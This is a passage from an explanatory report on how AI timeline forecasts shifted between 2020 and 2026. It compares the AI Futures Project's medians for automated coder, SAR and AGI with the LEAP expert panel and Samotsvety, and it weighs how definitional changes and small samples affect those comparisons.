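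Kokotajlo's version of the August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland and colleagues then kept the model's equations and parameter ranges the same and discarded every simulated future that didn't match the 1.7 figure, which comes close to isolating the effect of the evidence. In the remaining futures, the median date for SAR was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave later dates, from July 2027 to mid-2028.

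Outsiders can check only part of that evidence. Anthropic removed confidential material from the public report, and METR wrote that this included most of what would best help readers judge its main conclusions. As 凤凰网 notes, a published curve supports the 1.9 figure, but much less public evidence supports the 80% guess, on which the 1.7 depends.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but thought it should have come earlier. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many such revisions as people "fixing their failure to update previously", since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying how fast they were moving internally. Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

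In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that private information pointed towards earlier dates, and expected to revise the forecast in that direction within one to three months. A forecaster who expects to move to an earlier date already has a reason to do it immediately, so part of the shift recorded in April probably happened in December or earlier.

The three forecasters' estimates are also not independent. They share a model and discuss its inputs, and Kokotajlo lengthened one estimate partly out of deference to Lifland. A forecaster's median can also change for reasons unrelated to news. In a comment on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, another forecaster said their views were between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then looked at the numbers more carefully and decided their views were close to Lifland's. Averaging only three forecasts can't remove much of this noise.

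### Is "superhuman coder" the same as Automated Coder?

The AI 2027 forecasts used a milestone called superhuman coder. It required an AI that could match a company whose coders were all as good as its best one, each working 30 times faster, with 30 copies of each. AC only has to match the company's ordinary coding staff. The project calls superhuman coder "somewhat stronger". With Lifland's parameters in December 2025, the project's model put AC in late 2030 and superhuman coder about a year later.

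The superhuman coder and AC forecasts can't form one series, but comparing them still shows which way the forecasters moved. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for superhuman coder was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. AC is easier, so their AC medians at that time should have been no later than those dates. By January 2026, their AC medians were late 2029 and early 2032, so both must have moved later during 2025, probably by more than the gap between the two sets of dates.

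The same reasoning doesn't work for 2026. Comparing Kokotajlo's forecast of 2028 for superhuman coder with the November 2027 median for AC suggests a small move earlier, but a difference in wording that shifts the date by about a year could explain that by itself.

The definition of SAR has also changed, although the name hasn't. In AI 2027, an SAR had to match the best researchers sped up 30 times and 30 times as numerous, while the current version only has to match their ordinary productivity. The November update's headline says the intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 "after all", but an SAR in 2027 would now have to meet a lower standard than the one in the scenario.

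The two forecasters' past AGI medians provide a longer record. Lifland lists them in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), which uses AGI to mean an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| AGI median as of | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
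| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The April 2026 dates come from subtracting the shift of about 1.5 years that Kokotajlo and colleagues reported. Both forecasters' dates were later in April 2026 than in April 2025, even though the most recent change made them earlier. By November 2026, the project's forecasters put the chance of reaching this milestone before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

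Lifland's list goes back further, but the older entries mix questions. Kokotajlo's entry for early 2020 is 2050, inferred from a 40% answer to Metaculus' parity question, which Kokotajlo took to cover much more than its two-hour exam. The November 2020 entry is 2030, but it is for a "point of no return", after which people could no longer change the outcome, so the apparent 20-year shift within 2020 compares two different events. The 2050 date is also approximate, since assuming a constant yearly chance of arrival would give a median of 2047 from the same 40%.

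Several newspapers made a different mistake with the recent figures by comparing the scenario's date of 2027 with medians published at the end of 2025. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were later. A long tail of late possibilities pulls the median past the most likely year, so comparing the two can suggest a delay even when the forecast hasn't changed. Some articles also credited Kokotajlo with results based on Lifland's parameters.

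### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A larger panel would depend less on a few people. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, answers questions about AI every month. It had 339 experts when Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues described it in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

In Wave 8 (April and May 2026), the panel's median forecast for AGI was 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute counted a system as AGI only if it outperformed a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. On the same assumption, the median expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, and the superforecasters' median was 2047.

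This is a baseline and shows no shift yet. In Wave 8, the organisers repeated a question from the panel's opening wave for the first time, and it was about AI's impact on society. Wave 9 covered risks, and Wave 10 covered health, wealth and happiness, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

A later comparison will need the full wording of the question. A footnote in the Wave 8 report describes AGI as beating "top human performance", which is harder than beating the 90th percentile. The question also asks when the panel will agree that AGI exists, which could be years after an individual forecaster thinks it does. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises another of the panel's questions on similar grounds. The organisers had presented the answers as probabilities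 of rapid AI progress, but the question asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. Someone who sees a 25% chance of rapid progress, and thinks everyone would recognise it, should consider zero the most likely share.

In summer 2025 and again in Wave 8, people estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

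These small average changes combine larger moves in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute found that 15% of participants raised their answer by more than a level, 11% lowered it by more than a level, and 74% stayed within one. Surveying two separate samples would have shown the rise in the average but not how many people had changed their minds. At least 75 of the 339 experts are missing from the comparison, since the 264 participants include superforecasters. The experts who kept answering may have followed AI more closely than those who stopped.

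### Samotsvety in 2022 and 2023

Samotsvety is a group of forecasters with strong records, mostly on questions about politics and technology that resolve within a year. Epoch AI rated Samotsvety's AGI forecast the best of the judgement-based forecasts it reviewed. The group published two forecasts four months apart, with ChatGPT's release in between.

| | September 2022 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
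| What counts as AGI | AI that transforms the world as much as cheap, full replacement of human labor would | A system that passes an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human who can consult experts |
| Forecasters | 11 | 8 |
| By late 2042 | 32% | a little over 50% (interpolated) |
| By 2100 | 73% | 81% |

Samotsvety (2022) used a definition supplied by the FTX Foundation, which had requested the forecast. Samotsvety (2023) chose its own definition, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2041, and described the earlier probabilities as "a bit lower". The two forecasts' probabilities for 2042 differ by about 20 percentage points, which would be a large shift in four months if the question had been the same.

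Differences between definitions like these can change forecasts by much more than that. The XPT superforecasters gave a 50% chance that a system able to pass four tests would exist by 2060. Hadshar also reports a follow-up survey that used almost the same definition of AGI as the FTX Foundation, in which the superforecasters' median was a 13% chance by 2070. More people answered the follow-up and it offered no reward for accuracy, so wording may not explain the whole difference. Still, the difference is in the same direction as Samotsvety's apparent shift, with the later forecast using the definition based on human labor.

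Samotsvety's members may have pictured more similar events than the texts suggest, because the group told them in January to follow the spirit of the definition. The group also describes the participants in the two forecasts as "very similar", although there were three fewer answers. How it combined the answers hardly matters, since applying the September method to the January answers (dropping the highest and lowest and averaging the odds) gives 82% by 2100 instead of 81%.

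Membership matters more in such a small group. The eight forecasters' 50% years ranged from 2034 to 2060, and without the 2060 answer the average would have been 2039 instead of 2041. Samotsvety attributes its higher probabilities partly to time spent using new AI systems, and partly to more discussion and less reliance on general statistical arguments. Its method therefore changed along with its evidence, as the AI Futures Project's did.

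### Comparing the directions

Samotsvety's forecasts moved earlier over a period when Metaculus medians and ESPAI's HLMI date did too. Because Samotsvety's definition changed, this agreement is only weak evidence of which way forecasts moved and no evidence of how far.

During 2025, Kokotajlo's AGI median moved more than three years later, about as far as Metaculus' general AI median did between early 2025 and October. Metaculus' weak AGI median then moved five months later between November 2025 and March 2026, but Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their AC forecasts about a year and a half earlier between January and April. The different milestones could explain this. AC depends on coding, where the new evidence was strongest, while the weak AGI question requires, among other things, a Turing test and an Atari game. After June 2026 both sets of forecasts moved earlier, although the latest Metaculus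 medians predate the METR report.
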